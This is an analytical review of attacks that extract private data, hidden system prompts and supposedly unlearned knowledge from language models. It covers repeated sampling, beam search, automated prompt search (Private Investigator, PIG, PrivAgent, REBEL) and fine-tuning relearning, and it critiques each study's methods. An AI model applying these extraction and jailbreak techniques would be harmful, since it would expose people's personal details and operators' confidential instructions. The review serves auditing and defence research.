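The study covered three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions about 200 invented authors, and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters had to forget 20 of them. MUSE-News contains questions about BBC news articles and was used with Llama 2 7B. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and its biology section was used with Zephyr 7B. The unlearning methods included GradDiff, NPO, a variant of NPO called BLUR-NPO, and LoUK. GradDiff worsens the model's fit to the unwanted data while preserving its fit to the rest. NPO trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad ones.

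These are some of the TOFU results under unrestricted sampling, judged by a model that checks whether a response implies the correct answer.

| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
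| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The NPO row shows that some questions leak more readily than others. If every question had the same 20.6% chance of leaking per response, eight responses would leak the answers to 84% of them, but the measured figure is 47.6%. The ranking of the methods also changes with the number of responses. LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in one response but more in 128, although Reisizadeh and colleagues report that rankings mostly stay the same.

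They conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The retrained model's results weaken that conclusion. Its score also rose, from 16.9% to 62.2%, although it was never trained on data about the 20 authors, so the increase must come from guessing or errors by the judge. When asked which bus route replaced route 666, a model retrained without the relevant MUSE-News article gave the right answer, 669, within 64 tries. On TOFU, with 128 responses, GradDiff and NPO still leaked 21 and 12 percentage points more than the retrained model. BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked slightly less than the retrained model, so their high scores are poor evidence that the data survived.

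RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the ones that leak to the data to be forgotten. Its score of 4.1% is impressive for these questions, but RULE trains on the same questions that the test later asks, so the low score is weaker evidence about questions worded differently.

On MUSE-News, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one response to 0.94 with 128. Its accuracy on WMDP stayed at 26% regardless of the number of responses, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That wasn't successful unlearning either, since the model wrote gibberish when asked to answer in its own words.

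*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) extended repeated sampling on TOFU to 1,000 responses per question, as a baseline for a stronger attack. The share of the 400 questions on which the model leaked rose from 0% to 4.75% for IdkDPO, an unlearning method that teaches the model to answer "I don't know". For SimNPO, another relative of NPO, it rose from 2% to 34.5% after 100 responses and 45.25% after 1,000. For GradDiff, it rose from 0% to only 1.75%, whereas the earlier study found 83.5% after 128 responses. The two studies used different judges and probably differently tuned models, so neither figure describes GradDiff in general.

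### Temperature, top-p and beam search

The decoding settings belong in the threat model because they can change $q$ even when the model and prompt stay the same. Temperature divides the model's internal scores before they become probabilities, so a low value brings sampling close to greedy decoding. Top-$p$ sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

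In Reisizadeh and colleagues' TOFU tests, top-$p$ mattered more than temperature. Leakage hardly rose with more responses at $p = 0.2$, even at a temperature of 1, but it did rise at $p = 1$, even at a temperature of 0.2. This is probably because at $p = 0.2$, the most likely token is the only one that can be sampled whenever its probability is above 20%, which makes sampling almost greedy. A test run only at such a setting would miss leaks that an attacker could find by choosing a different setting.

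Beam search looks for likely outputs systematically instead of waiting for repeated sampling to produce them. At each step it extends several partial answers, called beams, with their most likely next tokens and keeps the best-scoring ones. *MEL-PETs Joint-Context Attack for the NeurIPS 2024 LLM Privacy Challenge* (Wang, Nakai and colleagues, 2024) used beam search to attack a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on synthetic conversations. Contestants had to recover personal details that the organisers had blacked out, and this attack searched for the answer that best fitted all the places where the same detail was missing.

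The contest's scoring appeared to accept any answer whose first 100 characters contained the detail, so the team joined all its beams into one answer for each detail. Each answer counted as one submission but contained many guesses. With 50 beams of four tokens, the top beam alone was right for 10.93% of the details in the development data, and all the beams together for 21.33%. On the test data, the joined answers scored 18.989%, which put the team in fourth place at the time of writing. The best settings depended on the number of guesses. Using 20 beams of seven tokens gave the best top-beam result, 13.18%, but only 18.51% when the beams were joined.

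An auditor can also use beam search to estimate how often ordinary sampling would leak a near-copy of a known passage. There are too many near-copies to check them all. Cooper and colleagues run a beam search that follows the sampling rule, keep the outputs within five token edits of the passage, and add up their exact probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the leak probability, since the search may miss some near-copies. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. It works because a 50-token output with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times, which keeps it close to the paths that beam search explores.

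Greedy decoding with exact matching extracted 0.61% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B. Counting every passage the model had at least a 0.001 probability of producing raised this to 1.42%, and also accepting near-copies raised it to 2.57%. Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly, but a 77.7% chance of producing it with different spacing around a dash. But one changed digit makes a phone number useless, so a tester looking for personal details should accept near-copies only in the text around them.

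## How does automated prompt search work, and what does it add?

Repetition keeps the prompt fixed and waits for the model to answer differently. Prompt search changes the prompt instead.

Finding the best prompt is an optimisation problem. Let $a$ be the secret, $M(\cdot \mid x)$ the distribution of the model's responses to a prompt $x$, and $\ell(y,a)$ a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the secret a response $y$ reveals. The search looks for the prompt with the highest expected score:

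$$\max_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\ell(y,a)]$$

If each response either leaks or doesn't, this expected score is the leak probability $q$ for that prompt. A search program can't try every prompt, so the best prompt it finds gives only a lower bound on the maximum expected score.

With $n$ secrets, a tester can look for one prompt that works well on all of them, or for a separate prompt for each. Writing $q_i(x)$ for the expected score of prompt $x$ on secret $i$,

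$$\max_{x}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(x)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x}\ q_i(x)$$

The right-hand side can be much larger, but it requires knowing which prompt works best for each secret, and usually only someone who already has the secrets can tell. A shared prompt is more useful to an outsider, who can find it using known secrets and then try it on unknown ones.

### The search loop

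In most searches, a program proposes a batch of prompts, sends them to the model, scores the responses, and revises the best prompts for the next round. It repeats these steps until it finds a leak or runs out of queries.

The score has to give partial credit to prompts that reveal part of the secret. Early in a search, almost no prompt reveals all of it, so a score that counts only exact matches would be zero for nearly every prompt. The program would then have no basis for choosing between prompts, and the search would be little better than random.

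The score is also noisy when the model samples its responses. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of causing a leak and the program tries 1,000 prompts once each, about ten will succeed, and the program will select them although they are no better than the rest. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, therefore ran each of 384 attacks 50 times against GPT-4o. They gave a language model pairs of similar attacks with different success rates and asked it to improve the instructions that generated the attacks. The improvement was smaller when they labelled each attack by a single try. The same statistical problem applies to searches for privacy leaks, although their attacks did not target private data.

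Prompt search is harder when the target is private data, because an attacker who wants an unknown phone number can't tell the right number from an invented one and so can't calculate $\ell(y,a)$. They have to optimise something else, and that choice largely determines what the search can find.

### Searching on a surrogate model

In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) tried to extract as many email addresses, phone numbers and names as possible from models fine-tuned on private emails. Their attacker sees the model's text and token probabilities, but not its weights or the emails. The attacker therefore searches for prompts on a surrogate, GPT-Neo, a small public model. Because GPT-Neo's training data is available, the attacker can count how many real details each prompt extracts.

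Each prompt is a single token, so the attacker can try the whole vocabulary. The surrogate generates 200 texts from each token, and the attacker keeps the 1% of tokens that produce the most personal details from the surrogate's training data. The surrogate then generates 2,000 texts from each of these. The attacker takes the best token and adds others until there are 20, favouring tokens that the surrogate represents very differently from those already chosen. This variety is meant to make the target model produce different kinds of text.

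The attacker then has 100 turns with the target model. In each turn, one prompt produces 2,000 texts. The attacker picks the prompt $x$ with the highest value of

$$S_N(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_x}} - c\,P_x$$

Here $N$ is the number of turns so far, $n_x$ is the number that used prompt $x$, and $c$ is a constant. $P_x$ is the average perplexity of the details the prompt has produced, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a text high probability, which is a sign of memorisation. The first term favours prompts the attacker has rarely used, and the second favours prompts whose results look memorised. The attacker can calculate both without knowing any true addresses.

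Keum and colleagues tested four small models, with 117 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on the Enron emails and, separately, on the mailing lists of a web standards body. Every attack could generate 200,000 texts per model. In 17 of 24 comparisons, at least one of the two versions of Private Investigator beat all four baselines.

The margins were mostly small. The headline figure of 1,254 extra email addresses comes from Microsoft's Phi-2, where Private Investigator found 6,079 and ordinary sampling from a start-of-text token found 4,825. But another baseline, which started from snippets of web text that had preceded contact details, found 5,732, so the gain over the best baseline was 347 addresses, or 6%. On GPT-Neo, Private Investigator led by 2,513 to 2,477. On Apple's OpenELM, it found 5,294, fewer than the 5,568 found by ordinary sampling.

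The search was more useful for finding addresses that other methods missed. On GPT-Neo, it found 2,513 addresses, including 534 that neither ordinary sampling nor an empty-prompt attack found. Ordinary sampling found 516 that the other two methods missed. Pooling the search with ordinary sampling would have given an auditor 3,112 addresses, although from twice as many texts.

The budget of 200,000 texts doesn't include the work done on the surrogate. In their instructions for reproducing the study, Keum and colleagues say that generating all the prompts from scratch takes about 600 GPU-hours. An attacker only has to do this once and can reuse the prompts on other models.

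Keum and colleagues count any generated detail that also occurs in the fine-tuning emails, so lucky guesses count too, which matters most for names. When they fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the Enron emails with differential privacy, the number of matching email addresses fell 96%, from 2,513 to 111. The number of matching names fell only from 24,590 to 7,943, probably because many were common names that the model could produce without having memorised anyone's email.

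### Searching with gradients

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, instead go after one named person's details and give the attacker the model's weights. Since the attacker doesn't know the right answer, PIG optimises the start of a reply. This opening, $R'$, agrees to help, names the person and the type of detail, and stops just before the detail itself. For a question $Q$, PIG looks for a context $C$ to put in front of it that minimises

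$$\mathcal{L}(C) = -\log P(R' \mid C, Q)$$

The context starts as five invented exchanges in which an assistant gives out invented details of the type being sought. PIG uses gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the loss, to pick 256 promising replacements per token. It then creates 512 versions of the context, each with one token replaced, keeps the version with the lowest loss and checks the model's reply. It stops when the reply contains something that looks like the detail, or after 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues ran this search in three ways: changing any token, only the invented details, or only the 64 tokens that most influence the loss. They counted a success if any of the three worked.

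In the main test, the system prompt contained the secrets and an instruction never to disclose them. The five invented exchanges alone recovered nothing from Llama 2 7B. GCG, an earlier gradient search that starts from random tokens, recovered 8.6% of the secrets, a collection of 29 fixed jailbreak techniques recovered 28.2%, and PIG recovered 91.4%.

PIG's total combines three searches, so it had more chances than GCG. This explains little of the gap on Llama 2. In a smaller comparison with 100 rounds per search, the best single version of PIG recovered 82.9%, all three together recovered 85.7%, and GCG recovered 2.9%. The extra searches mattered more on Llama 3 8B, where the best single version recovered 65.7%, all three together 88.6%, and GCG 28.6%.

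When a search for training data can't score the secret itself, it can find prompts that make a model answer without revealing the secret. Wang and colleagues asked four models for addresses from the Enron emails without giving any example addresses. The search met its objective of getting the models to stop refusing, and every reply then contained an email ending such as ".com", but none contained the right address. A model that has begun to answer can copy a secret from its context, but if it has to recall the secret from training, it can just as easily make one up.

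With five example addresses in the prompt, PIG recovered between 41% and 62.5% of the addresses, depending on the model. The 29 fixed techniques recovered between 38.5% and 65%, and did better than PIG on two of the four models. PIG recovered no addresses without examples, so some of its successes with them may be guesses based on the examples. Running the attack on people who don't appear in the emails would show how many.

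An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still benefit from this kind of search by running it on an open model. In tests on two models that are now old, prompts that had worked on open models recovered 77.1% of the secrets in the system prompt from GPT-4o and 31.4% from Claude 3.5, even when the models were told not to disclose them.

### Training a model to attack

*PrivAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Llama 3 8B, to write the attacks. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target responds, and the attacking model receives a reward based on how closely the response matches a hidden system prompt. Training makes prompts with high rewards more likely. The attacker needs only the target's text responses.

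The reward compares the system prompt with every stretch of the response of the same length, counts how many words would have to change to make the two match, and uses the closest stretch. Responses of about the right length get a small bonus. Nie and colleagues also made the first few words of each attack more random and rewarded attacks that differed from earlier successes, so that the attacking model wouldn't settle on one phrase.

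This reward requires known secrets, so they split their collection of system prompts into 88 for training and 58 for testing. They grouped similar prompts before splitting to keep near-copies of the training secrets out of the test. They then took the five best attacks from training, tried each ten times on every test secret and kept the closest response. The test measures how well an attack transfers to secrets not used in the search.

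On GPT-4o, the attack reached an average similarity of 0.745 to the hidden system prompt, compared with 0.655 for an evolutionary search called PromptFuzz and 0.471 for handwritten attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B, however, PromptFuzz did slightly better, with 0.795 against 0.784, and on Claude 3 Haiku the two were practically level. These are average similarities, so 0.745 doesn't mean that the attack recovered 74.5% of the system prompts.

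Nie and colleagues also tried the attacks on 12 applications from OpenAI's GPT Store. PrivAgent obtained what looked like the system prompt from all 12, and handwritten attacks did so from nine. Human reviewers judged success without knowing the true system prompts, so they could have accepted a convincing but made-up prompt.

PrivAgent's results for training data are harder to interpret because they measure the share of queries that succeeded, not the share of secrets recovered. On OLMo, an open model with a public training corpus, 5.9% of 20,000 queries produced text that matched the corpus, compared with 0.1% or less for fixed prompts. In its second stage, the search picks passages that OLMo has already partly reproduced and rewards the attacking model for recovering more of them, so many of the roughly 1,180 matches could be the same few passages.

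This table compares the three designs, with one result for each against its best baseline.

| Attack | Access to the target | What the search optimises | Budget | Result and best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Investigator | Text and token probabilities | Number of real details drawn from a surrogate | 200,000 texts per model, plus the surrogate search | 6,079 addresses, against 5,732 (Phi-2) |
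| PIG | Weights | Probability that the reply begins by agreeing | Per question, three searches of up to 500 rounds, with 512 variants per round | 91.4% of secrets, against 28.2% (Llama 2 7B) |
| PrivAgent | Text only | Similarity to known system prompts | Equal query limits in training, then 50 responses per test secret | Similarity of 0.745, against 0.655 (GPT-4o) |

Search helped most when a model could reveal the secret but refused to. Private Investigator attacked models with no refusal training, and its best prompts did only slightly better than good fixed prompts.

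### REBEL and unlearned models

Unlearning seems well suited to prompt search, because a model may have learnt only to avoid the questions its developers asked. Rybak and colleagues tested this by running REBEL, an evolutionary search, on one-billion-parameter Llama models that had supposedly forgotten some of TOFU's invented authors. REBEL runs a separate search for each of 400 questions. One copy of Qwen2.5 7B writes the prompts, and another judges the responses.

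In the first round, the writer produces 1,500 new versions of the original question. The judge compares each response with the true answer and gives it a score from 0 to 1. If the judge finds a leak, the search ends. Otherwise the 20 best prompts go through to the second round, where the writer produces 80 revisions of each. The next rounds start from the best 12, 8 and 5 prompts, with 50, 40 and 40 revisions of each. The maximum number of prompts is

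$$1500 + 20 \cdot 80 + 12 \cdot 50 + 8 \cdot 40 + 5 \cdot 40 = 4220$$

The writer's instructions depend on the score of the prompt it is revising. If the score is low, it must try a completely different approach. If the score is in the middle, it keeps the main idea and develops it. If the score is high, it makes only small changes.

Rybak and colleagues compared the search with asking the original question once and with collecting 1,000 sampled responses.

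| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| IdkNLL | 0.5% | 3.25% | 22% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| AltPO | 1.5% | 13.25% | 30% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

REBEL scored highest for every method. For IdkDPO, the number of questions with a reported leak rose from none to 88.

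The search results also don't match the usual measures of forgetting. Rybak and colleagues report three of these measures for TOFU, all on a scale where higher means more forgotten. NPO scored 0.61 and SimNPO 0.65 on word overlap with the true answer, and 0.91 and 0.94 on a measure based on extraction. The search succeeded on 36.25% of the questions for NPO and 60% for SimNPO, though a developer would conclude from those scores that the two methods were about equally good, with SimNPO slightly ahead.

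The two methods did differ substantially on the third measure, one minus the average probability of the true answer, where NPO scored 0.71 and SimNPO 0.94. But this difference also wrongly suggests that SimNPO leaks less. Even without a search, when the original question was sampled 1,000 times, SimNPO leaked more by 26.5 percentage points, a slightly wider gap than with REBEL.

A second benchmark gives the opposite ranking. On 100 multiple-choice questions from the biology part of WMDP, NPO and SimNPO had almost the same accuracy after unlearning, but REBEL succeeded on 60% of the questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. An attack succeeds when the right option becomes the model's most likely choice. With only four options, a search that is given the right one might succeed by pushing the model towards it. Running the same search towards a wrong option would show how easily the model can be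 pushed.

### Unequal budgets

REBEL could try up to 4,220 prompts per question, while the sampling baseline had 1,000 responses, so some of the difference in their results must come from the extra tries.

The sampling results give a rough idea of how much the unequal budgets matter. For SimNPO, going from 500 to 1,000 samples raised the success rate from 41.25% to 45.25%. If each further doubling added another 4 points, 4,220 samples would reach about 54%. That would account for more than half of REBEL's lead, so the unequal budgets are a serious problem for this comparison. They are a small problem for IdkDPO, where the same doubling added only 0.25 points. At that rate, 4,220 samples would reach about 5%, still far below REBEL's 22%.

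Even a comparison with equal numbers of tries wouldn't show why the search works, because REBEL both changes the wording thousands of times and uses feedback to choose the next wording. Variety alone might account for much of the gain. In preliminary tests on SimNPO, most of the different successful prompts were found in the early rounds. Rybak and colleagues argue that feedback helps because the accumulated number of high-scoring prompts grew from round to round, but an accumulated total can't fall, with or without feedback. A better comparison would give the prompt-writing model 4,220 attempts at rewording the question without showing it any scores.

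### When the prompt contains the answer

The more serious weakness is that Rybak and colleagues gave the true answer to the prompt writer, a small language model. They told it not to include the answer, or direct parts of it, in the prompt. This instruction probably prevents many of the crudest cases, but a small model may not always follow it, and the published procedure has no step that rejects prompts that violate it.

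One of the paper's own examples breaks this rule, because the prompts contain part of the answer. The question asks where an invented author, Hina Ameen, grew up and how this might have influenced her writing. The true answer says she grew up in Karachi, surrounded by a rich and diverse landscape. Both evolved prompts mention her childhood in Karachi. The model's final reply describes the city's varied landscape, and the judge counts it as a leak.

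A model trained on nothing about Hina Ameen could have written much the same reply, because the prompt supplied the city, and the coast and the desert are general knowledge about Karachi. The formal definition of extractability has the same flaw.

In the same example, the judge also made the opposite mistake, giving only 0.20 to the model's reply to the original question, which had named Karachi before any search. So the final verdict about the model may be right, but the evolved prompt is no evidence for it. Even the first reply could be a guess, because the author's name suggests Pakistan and Karachi is its largest city.

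A prompt can also give the answer away without containing it. In another example, the question is about an author's genre and the true answer is Star Wars. The successful prompt uses the word "universe" instead, which makes Star Wars a much easier guess. A filter for words from the true answer would not catch this prompt.

These examples mean that the 22% and 60% figures are not reliable lower bounds on what the models remember, though they don't show that most of REBEL's successes are false. The figures also don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed, since someone who already has the answer doesn't need to extract it. An auditor can reasonably use the answer to score responses, but if the prompt writer also has it, the answer can get into the model's reply through the prompt rather than from the model's memory.

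### Controls that would settle it

The simplest control would be to collect the same number of responses to the original question as to reworded versions, 4,220 each, and apply the same judge to all of them.

The next step is to hide the answer from the writer and show it only to the judge. The writer can then no longer copy the answer into a prompt, but the judge's scores can still pass on information about it. For example, a writer that has no information about Hina Ameen might write 100 prompts, each placing her childhood in a different city. If the model agrees with every prompt, the judge will give a high score to the one that mentions Karachi, the correct city, and the search will report a leak even though neither the writer nor the model had the answer. Selecting one prompt out of 4,220 can convey up to $\log_2 4220 \approx 12$ bits about the secret, while picking the right option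 in a four-way question takes only 2 bits.

Testing on unseen secrets also prevents this. The tester would run the search on half of the authors, freeze what it had learnt, and apply it once to the other half without using their answers. PrivAgent's test on 58 new system prompts works this way. REBEL's prompts are rewordings of particular questions, so they can't be reused directly, but a tester could train the prompt writer on one group of authors and have it write prompts for the rest. The success rate would probably be lower, because the attacker could no longer tailor each prompt to its answer, but it would be a much better estimate of what an outsider could do.

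A success on an unseen secret can still be a lucky guess, so the tester also needs a model that was never trained on the data, like the retrained TOFU model in the Leak@k study. The tester would rerun the search on that model with the same budget, writer and judge. Replaying the prompts that worked on the unlearned model would not be enough, because the search selected them based on the unlearned model's responses.

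The difference between the two models' success rates would then estimate how much of the reported leakage comes from the data. If REBEL succeeded on 45% of the questions with the model that never saw the authors and on 60% with SimNPO, only 15 percentage points could count as evidence of failed unlearning. A baseline that high is quite possible, since the retrained model in the Leak@k study reached 62.2% with ordinary sampling, although under a different judge.

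## Does unlearned data come back under stronger probing?

After unlearning, a model may stop revealing a secret because the information was removed from its weights, or because it was only suppressed, meaning the weights still contain it but the model doesn't output it. A tester can't distinguish removal from suppression by a refusal alone, because the model may reply the same way in both cases.

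Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the model's weights after training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in this case how much a model's weights reveal about a fact after unlearning. For example, if a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization began in 1948, its weights should look the same as if the true answer had been 1949 and the model had learnt and then unlearned that instead, apart from the randomness of training. This definition of unlearning only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess. Nobody can calculate mutual information for a real model, so testers look for attacks that would fail if the information were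 gone.

### How unlearning changes a model

*PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. It has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model, so methods such as GradDiff also train on data the developer wants to keep.

NPO, a preference-based method, minimises a loss that levels off:

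$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the original and the changed model give to the unwanted answer $y$, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. Once the answer is far less likely than it was, the loss is close to zero and training has little further effect. DPO, a related method, also trains the model to prefer a particular replacement, such as a refusal.

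RMU pushes a model's representations of unwanted text (the internal values the model computes while reading it) towards a fixed random direction. It keeps the representations of other text close to what they were.

These methods all change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026) contrasts them with inference-time methods, which alter the input, the internal values or the output while the model runs. Because inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged, they can only suppress information.

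### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling and REBEL's prompt search both got answers out of unlearned models, although guessing could explain some of those answers. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested simpler prompt changes on eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They turned questions into conversations or poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, and added irrelevant text before them. The multiple-choice questions were about hazardous biology, so the results are only indirect evidence about personal data.

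The unlearning method ELM clearly failed. It had cut a model's accuracy from 66.5% to around 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but irrelevant Hindi text raised it back to 57.3%. No other method showed a comparable rise. However, four of the others had also lowered the model's general ability, so their resistance may partly reflect a weaker model.

The result for RMU depends on how invalid replies are scored. Only 40% of the model's replies were a valid option letter, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave the rest the 25% expected from guessing, which brought the combined score down to about 30%. The higher accuracy of the valid replies may mean that some knowledge survived, or that the model gave valid replies mainly to easier questions. The researchers also read the model's preferred option directly from its output probabilities, which generally gave similar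 accuracies to the written replies. This is evidence against badly formatted answers hiding a lot of knowledge.

### Reading and changing the model's internals

A tester with white-box access can read the model's internal values as it processes a question. Jang and colleagues trained linear probes, small classifiers that try to predict the right answer from those values. (Elsewhere, "probes" means queries.) The classifiers could not usefully predict the answers from the RMU models. With ELM, they could predict the answers once the Hindi text was in the prompt.

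This kind of classifier can miss information that is in the weights but not active in the internal values for that prompt. Deeb and Roger point out that other researchers have jailbroken RMU models on which linear probes had failed. A failed probe, like a failed prompt, therefore does not show that the information is gone.

White-box access also lets an attacker change the model. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, tested 21 attacks and defences in a common framework, because earlier researchers had each tested their own attack under different conditions. They found that combining attacks that alter the questions with attacks that alter the unlearned model can recover more data than either kind alone. Fine-tuning the model was a more serious risk than quantisation, which stores the weights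 with fewer digits to save memory. The defences were generally not robust, and whether some of them worked depended on how many samples the attacker had.

### Fine-tuning on a little related data

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either with access to its weights or through a service that fine-tunes it on request, but who has neither the original model nor the full set of deleted data.

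Hu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then picked one book by each author and fine-tuned the model on other deleted questions that didn't mention that book. When unlearning had been light, the model produced the missing title more than 70% of the time. Recovery became harder as unlearning went further, and fine-tuning for more than 40 steps made the attack less effective.

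Fine-tuning on public information can also bring back unlearned text. Hu and colleagues made a model forget an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general facts about the characters. The model reproduced noticeably more of the excerpt than it had before the fine-tuning, although they tested only 15 passages.

A toy experiment suggests why unlearned data can come back. Researchers trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", and then made it forget the lists. Fine-tuning it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark" also made "Mark" more likely. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name without breaking the link between them. Seventeen fine-tuning steps restored the pair in every test when it had occurred seven times in the lists, but never when it had occurred once. If personal data behaves the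 same way, a phone number that appeared next to its owner's name many times is easier to recover than one that appeared once.

Recovery also depended on the fine-tuning text. Lists of women's names, which resembled the deleted lists of men's names, restored the pair in 20% of tests, compared with 9% for gibberish. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared sentence structure matters more than shared topic. If so, an attacker may not need facts about the target, only other questions and answers phrased in the same way.

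### PrivUn's three levels of attack

Chen and colleagues tested 19 variants of unlearning on personal details from the Enron emails. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on the emails and on news articles, then used each method to unlearn some of the details. At the lowest attack level, the attacker asks directly for a named person's details. At the next level, the attacker adds a few example answers to the prompt. At the highest level, the attacker fine-tunes the model on 50 samples, for three or ten passes, and asks again.

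The table shows the share of details recovered when the developer had identified and unlearned 20% of them. The last column shows how closely the model's answers to questions about the news articles match the correct answers.

| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained on the news only | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
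| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| "I don't know" training | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| RMU | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

DPO got a perfect result on direct questions, but adding a few examples to the prompt raised its recovery rate to the original model's level. Gradient ascent and NPO still suppressed the data when the prompt included examples, but not after fine-tuning. For 15 of the 19 methods, the recovery rate was more than 50 percentage points higher after fine-tuning than with direct questions. Fine-tuning also raised the original model's rate from 14.5% to 60.6%, so some of the increase comes from making the model better at answering this kind of question rather than from undoing the unlearning.

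Only RMU stayed low throughout, but its news score fell by more than two thirds. Its general knowledge score barely changed, so the model wasn't completely broken.

Unlearning also affected details that the developer hadn't identified. After gradient ascent on 20% of the details, the direct question recovered only 0.4% of the other 80%. Chen and colleagues call this a ripple effect. It was strongest for details that would have changed the weights in a similar way to the targeted ones during training (a correlation of 0.73), and was unrelated to who had emailed whom. Fine-tuning then brought back 54.7% of these other details, almost the same rate as for the targeted ones. A simple explanation is that the model had learnt to stop giving out contact details in general.

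### Shallow forgetting

Chen and colleagues argue that the data can be recovered because most methods change only the last part of the model. They compared the internal values of each layer, the successive stages through which a model processes text, before and after unlearning. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity under NPO stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28 and then dropped sharply. Under RMU, it fell to 0.83 at layer 20. They infer that the private information survives in the middle layers and that fine-tuning reconnects it to the output.

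Similar internal values suggest but don't prove that a layer contains a particular phone number. RMU's drop at layer 20 is unsurprising, because the researchers had set it to change the model from that layer onwards.

Their own method is better evidence that depth matters, because it varies the depth deliberately. It pulls the model's internal values back towards what they were before it was trained on the emails. Starting at layer 20, it kept the news score at 27.7 and cut recovery after fine-tuning to 34.1%, so about a third of the details still came back. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left recovery near 48%.

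### Does fine-tuning reveal the secret or teach it again?

The main objection to all these fine-tuning results is that the attacker may have taught the model the secret. The problem is obvious if the fine-tuning data contains the secret, but the data could also supply clues or a pattern that makes the secret easy to guess.

Deeb and Roger's control is to fine-tune on some of the removed facts and test on others. They choose facts that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on 628, and ask about a separate 157. The fine-tuning data says nothing about those 157, so if the model gets them right well above the rate of guessing, the information must have been in the weights. They report

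$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate for facts learnt in pre-training was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. This rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53% after the attack, which restores about 79% of the original margin over guessing.

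The result was different for invented birthdays, which are closer to private data and which the model had learnt by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so these two models scored below 35% after the attack. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% with the same kind of fine-tuning, so the test found almost no trace of the birthdays in these two models.

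Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is for pre-training data. But Chen and colleagues also used fine-tuned facts in PrivUn, and most came back. One possible reason is that they chose each method's settings to keep the model useful, which can weaken unlearning.

Deeb and Roger checked whether this kind of test can find information known to be present by deliberately hiding birthdays in a model. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays raised it back to 83%. A low recovery rate still doesn't prove that the information was removed, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and uncovering some facts might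 then not uncover the rest.

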